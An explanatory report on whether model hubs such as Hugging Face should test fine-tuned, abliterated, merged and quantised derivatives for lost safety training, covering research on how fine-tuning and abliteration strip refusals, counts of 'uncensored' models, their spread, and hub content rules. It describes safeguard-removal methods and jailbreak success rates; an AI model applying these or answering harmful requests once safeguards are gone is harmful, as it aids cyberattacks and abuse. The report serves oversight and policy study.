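# Should Model Hubs Screen Fine-Tuned Derivatives for Lost Safety Training?

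## Model hubs, derivatives and the loss of safety training

A model hub is a site where people upload and download AI models. Hugging Face is the leading one, and others include Civitai, ModelScope and the Ollama library. Hubs carry models released by AI companies and modified copies posted by other people. Some of these copies carry out harmful requests that the original refuses. When a user uploads a modified copy of a well-known model, the hub can distribute it as is, or first compare it with the original to check whether the changes have weakened its safety training.

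Hugging Face already removes models occasionally. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but that many models with tags advertising missing safeguards remained. More than 6,500 models had such tags in July. These tags identify only models whose developers choose to advertise missing safeguards, so they miss models whose developers weakened the safeguards without noticing.

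### Open weights, hubs and inference hosts

A language model consists of its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and a fairly short program for computing with them. Some companies keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model's answers. The developers of open-weight models, such as Meta with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen, publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that these developers can then no longer filter the model's inputs and outputs or cut off a user who abuses it. Any safeguard that remains has to be in the weights, where the person who downloads them can alter it.

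Each model on Hugging Face has a page with storage for its files and a "model card" on which the uploader describes the model. In September 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reported that the hub had more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users. That is far too many models for people to examine by hand. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The sale has not closed, and Nvidia is aiming for the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

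An inference host is a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells or gives away access to its answers. Hubs and hosts overlap, since Hugging Face also lets visitors try many models in the browser and connects programmers to outside hosts. Because a host handles every request, it can filter or refuse any of them, and it can withdraw a model from all its customers at once. A hub that only distributes files loses control of each copy once it is downloaded, so the case for screening by hubs concerns what happens before download.

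### Kinds of derivative

A derivative is a model made by altering another model, called the base model. If W is the base model's weights and W′ is the derivative's, the weight difference is ΔW = W′ − W. Derivatives differ in how ΔW is produced and in what the uploader posts.

Fine-tuning means training the base model further on new examples, such as medical questions paired with good answers. Each training step changes the weights slightly to make the desired answer more probable. When a developer fine-tunes the whole model, nearly every weight can change.

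An adapter achieves much the same with a far smaller file. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The developer freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change to the weights: ΔW = BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and an adapter of rank 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The uploader can post the adapter alone, but it cannot run without its base model, so a hub would have to load the right base model to test it.

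A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, and so has more than one base. A weight edit changes a model's weights by direct calculation, without further training. The weight edit that matters most here is abliteration, which suppresses the model's internal signal for refusing and leaves most of its other behaviour intact. It also takes less compute than fine-tuning.

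Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with less precision. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* encourages developers to post quantised copies for users with limited computing power.

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* page lists fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised copy as the possible relations between a derivative and its base model. It has no separate entry for weight edits, and the uploader fills in the name of the base. Derivatives also have derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traces family trees that vary widely in size and structure. If a model in the middle of such a tree has weakened safety training, quantised copies and merges made from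 it can inherit the weakness, even if their makers never touched the safety training.

### What safety training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The resulting pretrained-only model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but has not yet been trained to refuse dangerous questions. Further training makes it an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model learns from requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the training favours the ones they prefer. Refusals come from this later training, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe the result as safety rules embedded in a pretrained model to restrict its behaviour in use.

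Safeguards that restrict a model's use of knowledge can leave that knowledge in place. Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested this by measuring compliance and knowledge separately. To measure compliance, they asked each model 1,111 open-ended questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and an automated judge decided whether the model had answered or refused. To measure knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related subjects, mostly harmless in themselves, and recorded which of the four options the model rated most probable, so a refusal could not hide the model's knowledge. They ran both tests before and after removing the safeguards by abliteration (which they call refusal ablation) or fine-tuning.

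The original Llama-3 models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. After removal, compliance rose to as much as 95% by the researchers' own summary, and their detailed results for some abliterated models run higher still. Knowledge scores barely moved. The figures for biology, from Dombrowski and colleagues, are these:

| Model | Compliance, original | Compliance, abliterated | Knowledge, original | Knowledge, abliterated |
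|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 67% | 57% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 98% | 73% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 99% | 82% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75% | 92% | 67% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 99% | 75% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21% | 98% | 84% | 84% |

The 5% figure does not describe open-weight models in general. The unmodified Qwen2.5 models complied with between a fifth and three quarters of the biology questions, and Llama-3.3-70B was an exception within its own family.

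Bad actors also gain more from removing the safety training of larger models. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying compliance by knowledge, which gives about 0.38 (0.67 × 0.56) for the abliterated Llama-3.2-1B and about 0.81 for the abliterated Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers acknowledge that the product is a rough proxy. Choosing the right option in a multiple-choice test is easier than giving somebody instructions that work, so the estimate may be too high. Still, it is evidence against the hope that a stripped model will be too damaged to be useful. Fine-tuning did reduce the Llama models' quality, typically by 10 to 30 points on harmless trivia questions, but abliteration hardly reduced it.

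It is less clear why models lose refusals so much more easily than knowledge. Qi and colleagues infer from their attacks that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe a more specific account, in which refusal depends on a small part of the space of possible weight changes and ordinary training overwrites it. They note that other researchers dispute this account, having found that safety and ability do not separate so cleanly. Experiments do show the asymmetry clearly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning two Llama 3 models on only 100 harmless examples raised their rates of compliance with harmful requests from zero to 59.6% and 85.7%. Two other abilities that the models had acquired through training declined far less.

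### Accidental and deliberate loss

Those 100 examples were harmless, so a developer can weaken a model's safety training without intending to. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After fine-tuning, the share of responses graded 5, the most harmful, rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers suggest that the new training may make the model forget some of its earlier safety training, or that training a model to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless.

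Later work finds that the effect varies widely. Seth and colleagues saw one model's refusal rate fall by 64.5 percentage points after training on computer code and another's by 0.3, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that one model in their experiments became safer. The subject of the training data therefore does not reliably show whether a derivative has lost safety training.

Deliberate removal is more reliable. In the same 2023 study, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Makers of deliberately weakened models usually call them "uncensored", and some now sell access to them. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the start-up Abliteration offers a hosted version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, without its built-in refusals.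 The company says the model keeps its reasoning and coding abilities, and advertises it for offensive cyber work and security testing. The company's models still do not produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

A hub cannot conclude from a large loss of safety training that the uploader meant to cause it, because accidental losses can exceed deliberate ones. Dombrowski and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 conversations in which every answer was safe, many of them outright refusals, and its compliance on biology rose from 0% to 86%. Fine-tuning the same model on 51 harmful examples raised it only to 73%. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each step) and smaller batches of examples generally made the loss worse, and a developer may choose either for reasons unrelated to safety.

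How a check helps still depends on the developer's intent. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think that most well-intentioned developers probably do not know that their models have become less safe. These developers would learn something from a test result, and might repair the model or at least warn its users. Seth and colleagues reasonably observe that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the damage, but this helps little if that person does not think to look. The maker of an "uncensored" model already knows it is less safe, so a check by the hub would matter only if someone acted on the result.

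### What counts as a safety regression

A compliance rate is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a model carries out instead of refusing. A safety regression is a rise in that rate from base to derivative:

safety regression = compliance rate of the derivative − compliance rate of the base.

The abliterated Llama-3.1-8B in the table has a regression of 98 percentage points. The abliterated Qwen2.5-1.5B complies with 92% of the requests, but its regression is only 17 points because its base already complied with 75%. Regression therefore measures what the derivative's maker changed, not how dangerous the derivative is. A derivative of a pretrained-only model may comply with nearly everything and show no regression, since its base had no safety training to lose. A hub that cared mainly about danger would want the compliance rate itself and some estimate of what the model can do.

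Hubs face other problems that this kind of comparison does not address. Model files can hide malware that attacks the computer of whoever opens them, and Hugging Face already scans for it. A weakened derivative can pass that scan, because removing safety training changes the model's weights and doesn't require hostile code. Models built to depict real people, such as an image-generator adapter that reproduces one woman's face, could easily pass a test for missing refusals, because the harm comes from an ability that the maker added.

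It is an open question whether hubs can screen uploads for safety regressions. They would have to establish which base model each upload came from and measure how its behaviour had changed. They would also have to do this for a very large number of models without flagging too many sound ones or missing those whose makers try to hide the change. Whether hubs should screen is also open to question, since some people have legitimate uses for a model that refuses less, and a maker whom one hub turns away can post the same file elsewhere.

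## How weakened models spread and what removing them changes

Three studies have counted weakened models on Hugging Face, with totals ranging from 8,608 to 12,360. The totals differ mainly because the researchers counted different things over different periods. All three studies counted repositories, the pages where users post model files, and several repositories often hold the same model in different formats.

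### Three counts and what they measure

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Garcia, May and colleagues at the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had posted. GPT-5 sorted the resulting 17,727 repositories and rejected 30% as irrelevant, leaving 12,360 dating from January 2024 to early March 2026: 3,471 original weakened models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 harmful training datasets. The researchers did not check GPT-5's labels by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

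*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched only for keywords in names, tags and model cards. It found 8,608 repositories of text-generating models by September 2025, when the hub held more than 2 million models of all kinds. The keywords included "uncensored" and "jailbreak" but also "roleplay", and a role-play model may not have lost any safety training.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives another count, of 11,598 models. Its classifier examined 17,104 candidates, most of them gathered by keyword. The "more than 700,000" models among which the paper describes finding them are all the language models that Hugging Face hosted in June 2024. The classifier labelled each model partly by its links to the models and datasets it was built from. For example, the card for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B does not mention safeguards, but it names a training dataset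 known to contain harmful material. On models that the researchers had labelled in advance, the classifier was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching. Those labels came from the models' descriptions and tags, so the score measures how well the classifier recovers what makers disclose and is weaker evidence about how the models behave.

Lin and colleagues also use a broader definition. They include any model without proper safeguards, even pretrained-only models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most downloaded model on their list.

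| Study | Period | How it chose repositories | Total | Compressed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to March 2026 | Keywords, then GPT-5 | 12,360 | 66% |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | Keywords | 8,608 | At least 54%, judging by file format |
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | Mostly keywords, then links to other models and datasets | 11,598 | 75% |

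Like tag counts, these searches miss most models that lost their safety training by accident. The totals are best read as rough counts of models whose makers wanted fewer refusals, with some ordinary models mixed in.

Two of the studies also ran a sample of the models. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the answers, and on a sample of 300, its judgement of compliance matched Sokhansanj's in all but one. However, Sokhansanj did not compare each modified model with its own base, so the 61-point gap does not measure how much safety the models lost through modification.

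Lin and colleagues compared derivatives with their bases. They sampled 12 weakened models from each of four methods, identified their base models, and gave all the models 55 harmful prompts. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, which probably inflates all the compliance rates somewhat.

| How the maker produced the derivative | Compliance, base | Compliance, derivative | Change in points |
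|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% | +57.0 |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% | +55.5 |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% | +3.4 |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% | −3.8 |

Merging and compression look harmless in these studies because the models used were usually weakened already. If a hub compared each compressed copy only with its immediate parent, it would find no regression in most of the repositories counted. To detect the weakening, it would have to trace the copy back to the model whose developer did the safety training and compare the two.

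### From maker to application

Typically, one person removes the refusals from a model and posts the weakened version, another compresses it, and a programmer builds the compressed copy into an application. Garcia and colleagues followed all these stages.

Researchers found at least 1,055 accounts that had posted an original weakened model, and 61% of these had posted only one. Weakening a model became much easier in November 2025 with the spread of Heretic, a free program that performs abliteration with a single typed command. Makers posted about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Heretic accounts for only part of this growth, since it produced 54% of the originals in early 2026. At that share, other methods yielded roughly 155 a month, well above the earlier average of 89 for all methods.

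The people who compress and repost weakened models are mostly a different group from those who make them. Garcia and colleagues counted at least 1,011 accounts that posted compressed copies, and only 24% of makers also did this. There are on average 2.4 compressed copies for each original, but the copies are spread unevenly. Other accounts made about 1,800 from the 192 originals of a single maker, huihui-ai. Three accounts posted 52% of all the copies. The largest, mradermacher, posted 2,905 and takes public requests for models to convert.

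It is hard to say how much people use these copies compared with the originals. Sokhansanj identified quantised models from the repositories' descriptions and found that they made up 47.5% of repositories but received only 10.1% of downloads. Yet mradermacher, an account that specialises in compressed copies, received 21.5% of the downloads in the same dataset. The descriptions are often incomplete, so the 10.1% may well be too low. Hugging Face's counter also includes repeat downloads by the same person and omits downloads from other hubs.

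Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that use or recommend a weakened model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The researchers classified 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that the developer designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the missing safeguards. They classified the rest as ambiguous.

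The 25% figure is uncertain. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 GitHub applications by hand, and the reviewers judged most of them benign and only 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. The two studies used different lists of models and defined malice differently. Both also counted published code, which indicates interest but not how many people used an application or whether anyone was harmed.

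There is better evidence that some criminals get models from hubs. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 posts that mentioned 61 of the models on their list. In one, an experienced user explained how to build a "DarkGPT" for writing malicious code and recommended several ready-made uncensored models for it. Other posts advertised WormGPT, a criminal chatbot service whose operators claimed it ran on GPT-J-6B. That early open model is also on the researchers' list, but if it is pretrained-only, a check for safety regressions would not flag it.

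Companies that host models for inference can also pay for weakened models, supply them to the hubs and earn money from running them. Venice, one such company, hired the creator of Dolphin, a well-known family of uncensored models, to weaken a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Venice reports that the result refuses only 2.2% of requests. According to Garcia and colleagues, hobbyists then posted 73 copies of this model on Hugging Face, and 77 GitHub repositories use either the model or Venice's paid service. Venice also sells access to a model abliterated with Heretic.

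Other hosts don't distribute their weakened models through hubs. Abliteration, the start-up that sells a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, does not offer the modified weights for download, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). A hub could remove every weakened copy of GLM-5.3 without affecting that business.

### What a removal leaves behind

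A compressed copy is a complete set of files in someone else's account, so it still works if a hub deletes the original. So do any copies people have already downloaded. Garcia and colleagues conclude that action against makers does little to reduce availability. Their example is Triangle104, an account with 936 compressed copies that disappeared from Hugging Face after they collected their data. They write that its models persist in copies elsewhere, but they don't report how many of the 936 remain available.

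Copies also spread from one hub to another. Lin and colleagues looked for their 11,598 models on five other hubs and found 3,826 of them, or 33%, on at least one. Nearly all were on two Chinese hubs, OpenCSG and ModelScope. The researchers searched by account and model name, so they would have missed renamed copies.

The clearest case of re-uploading involves image generators. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. Users had made many of these models to create sexual images of women without their consent. Before the deadline, a group organised on Discord to save the models and post them on Hugging Face, and one member supplied a program for uploading them in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 reappeared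 there.

The uploaders gave the models uninformative names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face found nothing. Visitors went instead to a separate website, where entering a model's old name, old address or hash (a short code computed from a file, which identifies exact copies) gave them a link to the new page. The reporter found the models the same way, using a list of deleted models from two researchers at the University of Zurich.

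Civitai's ban did not eliminate the models, but it may have reduced their reach. The Zurich researchers found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the 5,000 on Hugging Face were at most a tenth of the total at that point. However, the group was still uploading and may have stored others elsewhere. Anyone who wanted a model also had to know about the separate website. Because the archive listed the files by their hashes, Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies if Civitai had shared its list, but an uploader can get around a hash list by changing a file slightly.

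Hubs have a more promising place to act because copying and downloads are concentrated in a few accounts. In Garcia and colleagues' data, the three busiest copying accounts posted about half of the compressed copies. In Sokhansanj's data, five of 1,303 accounts received 60.6% of downloads, and 20 accounts received 85.8%. A hub that persuaded a handful of accounts to stop converting flagged models could affect more of the supply than one that pursued a thousand makers separately. It could also apply a finding about one original to every copy derived from it, without testing each one.

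This advantage may not last. Garcia and colleagues attribute the concentration to automation and teamwork, and they saw no sign that the accounts coordinate with the makers. Other people can automate the same conversions, and Hugging Face offers a tool for making them. Shutting down the big accounts would also remove ordinary models. RichardErkhov, the third largest, has posted more than 26,000 models, of which a small share are weakened.

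### Marginal harm

The main objection to removing weakened models is that it is pointless, because anyone who wants one can make it in minutes. This argument is about marginal harm, meaning the additional harm that a hub causes by distributing the weakened copy. If everyone who wanted a weakened model could easily make an equivalent one, the marginal harm would be close to zero.

A good deal of evidence suggests that removing refusals takes little money or effort. Heretic does it with one command. Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Another team cited there used only 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had refused. Larger models cost more. Vonk (2026) estimates in *Open weights, no brakes* that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about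 $1,200, which is more than a curious teenager would spend but trivial for a criminal group.

Even so, people don't always do what they easily could, and the application data suggest that convenience matters a great deal. Garcia and colleagues found that developers were creating about 30 applications with weakened models a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025 and coincided with improvements to Ollama, which lets a user download and start a model with one command. Heretic made weakened models easy to produce only months later. About 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family, which is available by default in Ollama's library, powers 499 applications. Huihui-ai's models power 109, despite their 1,800 copies on Hugging Face.

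This is suggestive but not conclusive. Programmers may have been building more AI applications of every kind in 2025, and that trend cannot be distinguished from Ollama's effect by timing alone. The data also end about four months after Heretic's release, too soon to show its full influence on use. None of the three studies measured what users did after a hub removed a model, which a good estimate of marginal harm would require.

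The likely effect of removal therefore depends on who wants the model. The "anyone can do it" argument is strong for a skilled attacker with a specific target, who can run Heretic or pay for the fine-tuning and loses perhaps an afternoon. It is weak for someone who would follow a forum guide but has never modified a model, because that person might give up or settle for a weaker one. It is also weak for developers who pick up a weakened copy without realising it. Removal protects them because they have no reason to look for a replacement.

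The threat from skilled attackers depends on what the best open-weight models can do, and that threat rose sharply in 2026. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August. A month later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests comparing it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders because it could build cyberattacks. In one test, each model had 410 attempts at turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a complete working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, according to Vonk's account. In another test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor scored zero.

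An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous, but the research group Epoch AI got a similar result with Firefox.

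These tests used GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it, but they are a fair guide to what a weakened copy could do, since abliteration leaves most abilities intact. They also undercut part of the case for screening. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks, so a malicious user of the original has little need for a weakened copy.

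Observers also disagree about how much damage such models do in practice. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued more than a month after the release that little had visibly changed and that an open release of Mythos Preview would have been manageable. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written in late October after a rush of serious software flaws had come to light, he largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, an attacker still has to get people to visit the malicious page. The security researcher Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, is more worried about attackers and expects them to use fine-tuned open models to run long romance and investment scams with little supervision. But Saxe also thinks the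 debate should move beyond trying to deny attackers access.

Both of them are writing about open models in general. The marginal harm of a weakened derivative depends heavily on its base model, because a derivative can add little harm if the base already refuses very little. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks it was set, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported. No derivative of GLM-5.2 could therefore show a safety regression on those tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was less critical, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's safeguards and security as mixed.

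## What hub rules and model licences say about derivatives

A hub could act against a weakened derivative today under its own content rules or the base model's licence. Hugging Face's rules mostly concern what a model is designed for and leave the company wide discretion over everything else. Licences differ so much that removing a model's refusals may break several terms of one licence and none of another.

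### Hugging Face's content policy

Hugging Face opened its hub without a content policy, and *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) traces how the company adopted one. Its first terms of service, from May 2021, required little more than that users' content not be misleading or unlawful. In August 2022 the company introduced a policy with clear guidelines for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets it only invited feedback. In June 2023 it replaced that policy with a list of restricted content that also covered models.

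The current version is dated April 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that archives the terms of online platforms, found it still in place in October 2026. ConductAtlas records it as part of the terms of service that bind every user. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* lists the bans most relevant to weakened models. Users may not post content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them, or content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. The policy also bans fraudulent content such as phishing, sexual content made without the consent of the people in it, and all sexual content involving minors. The 2023 list, which Gorwa and Veale reproduce, included content that promotes "high-risk activities" such as weapons development and self-harm.

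None of these bans depends on how often a model refuses. An abliterated model breaks the rule on unauthorised access if its maker designed it for that purpose. Stokel-Walker points out that removing the safeguards does not by itself show such a purpose. The wording on generating malicious code could be read to cover any model that will write malware on request. But that reading would also cover many ordinary coding models, including some that their developers released with weak safeguards, and Hugging Face plainly does not apply the wording that way.

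Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. ConductAtlas indexes this as a duty of Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone. A developer could meet it in part by testing the model's refusals on those two subjects before and after fine-tuning. This clause is the closest the policy comes to requiring checks for safety regressions, but it covers only two kinds of harm and leaves the checking to the uploader.

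Hugging Face could remove a weakened derivative under its existing rules. It reserves the right to moderate other content in response to "evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning", a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) also allow removal at the company's "sole discretion" whenever it has a concern. These terms allow the company to screen derivatives, but uploaders cannot tell from the text how much refusal behaviour a model could lose before the company would remove it.

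Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds on which a hub might judge a model: the use its maker intended, the misuse that has already happened, and the ways people could use it. Intended use is the easiest to judge, because a moderator can read the model's name and description. Finding misuse requires somebody to monitor what happens after download, and judging potential use requires expertise and testing. Hugging Face's list relies heavily on words such as "designed", "created for" and "promotes", which mostly concern intention. Comparing a derivative with its base would measure potential use, so adopting that test would change both how much the company checks and what kind of evidence it acts on.

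In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face also expressed a preference for light intervention. It described consent as a core value and promised to encourage agreement between users and the people who post models, "intervening only when necessary". Consent is a helpful standard when a model reproduces a woman's face without her permission, but it gives less guidance about a text model that will explain how to attack a power station, because no identifiable person's consent is at issue.

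### What the hub scans

Hugging Face checks the files in every upload for threats to the person who opens them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. ClamAV, an antivirus program, scans each file for known malware. A second program examines files in pickle, a Python format that can include code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. A third looks for passwords and access keys that the uploader left in by mistake. Two outside security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, run further scans. If none of the scans finds a problem, the hub marks the model "Safe".

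That label describes only the file, not how the model answers. According to Stokel-Walker, the makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative on Hugging Face told users they had tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what a person types. A scan of the weights could not find the ransomware, because it would appear in the model's answers.

Existing scans show that a hub can check uploads on a very large scale. Digregorio and colleagues write that by April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Users can see the results before they download a model, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide for the general public from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The hub could show the result of a behavioural test in the same place, but producing it would take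 much more computing, because the hub would have to run the model and grade its answers instead of just reading a file.

### Other hubs

Digregorio and colleagues compared five hubs and found documented security scanning only at Hugging Face. Kaggle, Google's data science platform, published no documentation of such scanning for models its users contribute. It relied mainly on standard file formats and on isolating the online notebooks where people run code.

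GitHub's rules developed from disputes over hacking tools. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed a researcher's demonstration of how to exploit four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program, while hackers were already using those flaws. Security researchers objected strongly. GitHub's draft of a new policy would have banned tools that support active attacks. After consultation, according to Gorwa and Veale, it settled on a narrower rule, aimed at cases where its own servers deliver malware in an attack. A tool's capacity for misuse is not enough to get it removed under this rule, and GitHub still carries Metasploit, a collection of working exploits that professionals use to test their clients' defences, and Heretic, the abliteration program.

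Civitai deals mainly in image generators. Its 2023 rules, also described by Gorwa and Veale, banned suggestive images of real people, and the site used Amazon's image-recognition software to tag uploaded pictures. Human moderators reviewed new images from a model if its uploader had marked it as representing a real person or a minor. Someone making sexual images of an acquaintance would have little reason to mark the model that way. Civitai has since banned all models of real people, but that rule also concerns what a model depicts rather than whether it has lost safety training.

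What Ollama and ModelScope host is a better guide to what they allow than any published rule on refusals. Ollama offers the uncensored Dolphin models in its own library, so it evidently accepts some deliberately weakened models. Lin and colleagues found nearly all the copies they traced outside Hugging Face on two Chinese hubs, one of which was ModelScope. However, a model's presence on a hub does not prove that the hub permits it, because hubs often fail to enforce their rules.

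### The rules in use

Hugging Face faced its first well-known dispute over a derivative in 2022, when it still had no policy for models. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism. He used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to post more than 30,000 anonymous messages on the same board. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it or try it in the browser.

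Three days after the upload, Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, joined the discussion on the model's page. He called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but said the model could stay if Kilcher added clearer warnings and turned off the features that let people run it without technical skill. The staff later blocked access completely. Gorwa and Veale report that one user objected that "a model is a tool". The company had no written rule to cite in reply.

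A test for safety regressions would not have helped Hugging Face decide what to do about GPT-4chan, because the model it was fine-tuned from, GPT-J, had no safety training to lose. GPT-4chan was objectionable because it had learned abuse from its training data and because its maker had already released it on the public. The staff could learn both facts from his description and video.

Hugging Face had a policy by October 2026, and it may have been applying it when it removed a version of GLM-5.3 early that month. A user called Audnai had uploaded the model with "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber" in its name. Stokel-Walker found in November that Audnai's other abliterated version of GLM-5.3 was still available to users who accepted its conditions. Audnai claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. An "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, another open-weight model, was also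 still available. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model and left others.

The company has not explained why it removed Audnai's model, so other uploaders cannot know which rule Audnai broke. The obvious explanation is that the model's name included a forbidden purpose. If so, an uploader can avoid removal by giving the same weights a different name. But the company left up a version of DeepSeek with "Cybersecurity-Unleashed" in its name. It also left up the GLM-5.3 derivative whose makers boasted of ransomware and advertised the model as "built for offensive cybersecurity". The company may have acted only on models that somebody reported, or it may have received a complaint about Audnai's in particular.

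It is also unclear how much safety training the removed model had lost. Fasano and colleagues say GLM-5.3 was released "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". An abliterated copy complied with every harmful request in one set of their tests, according to Stokel-Walker. If the original already complied with many of them, a screen that measures the loss of safety relative to the original could give a low score to a model that Hugging Face thought dangerous enough to remove.

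Clearer rules do not guarantee enforcement. Hugging Face has long banned sexual content made without consent, yet in July 2025 reporters easily found models there for making such images of celebrities, including one that produced a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. After they sent the company links to models, it removed some but left others up and did not ban the most prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A spokeswoman said the team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it, but she did not answer when asked whether the company looked for it proactively.

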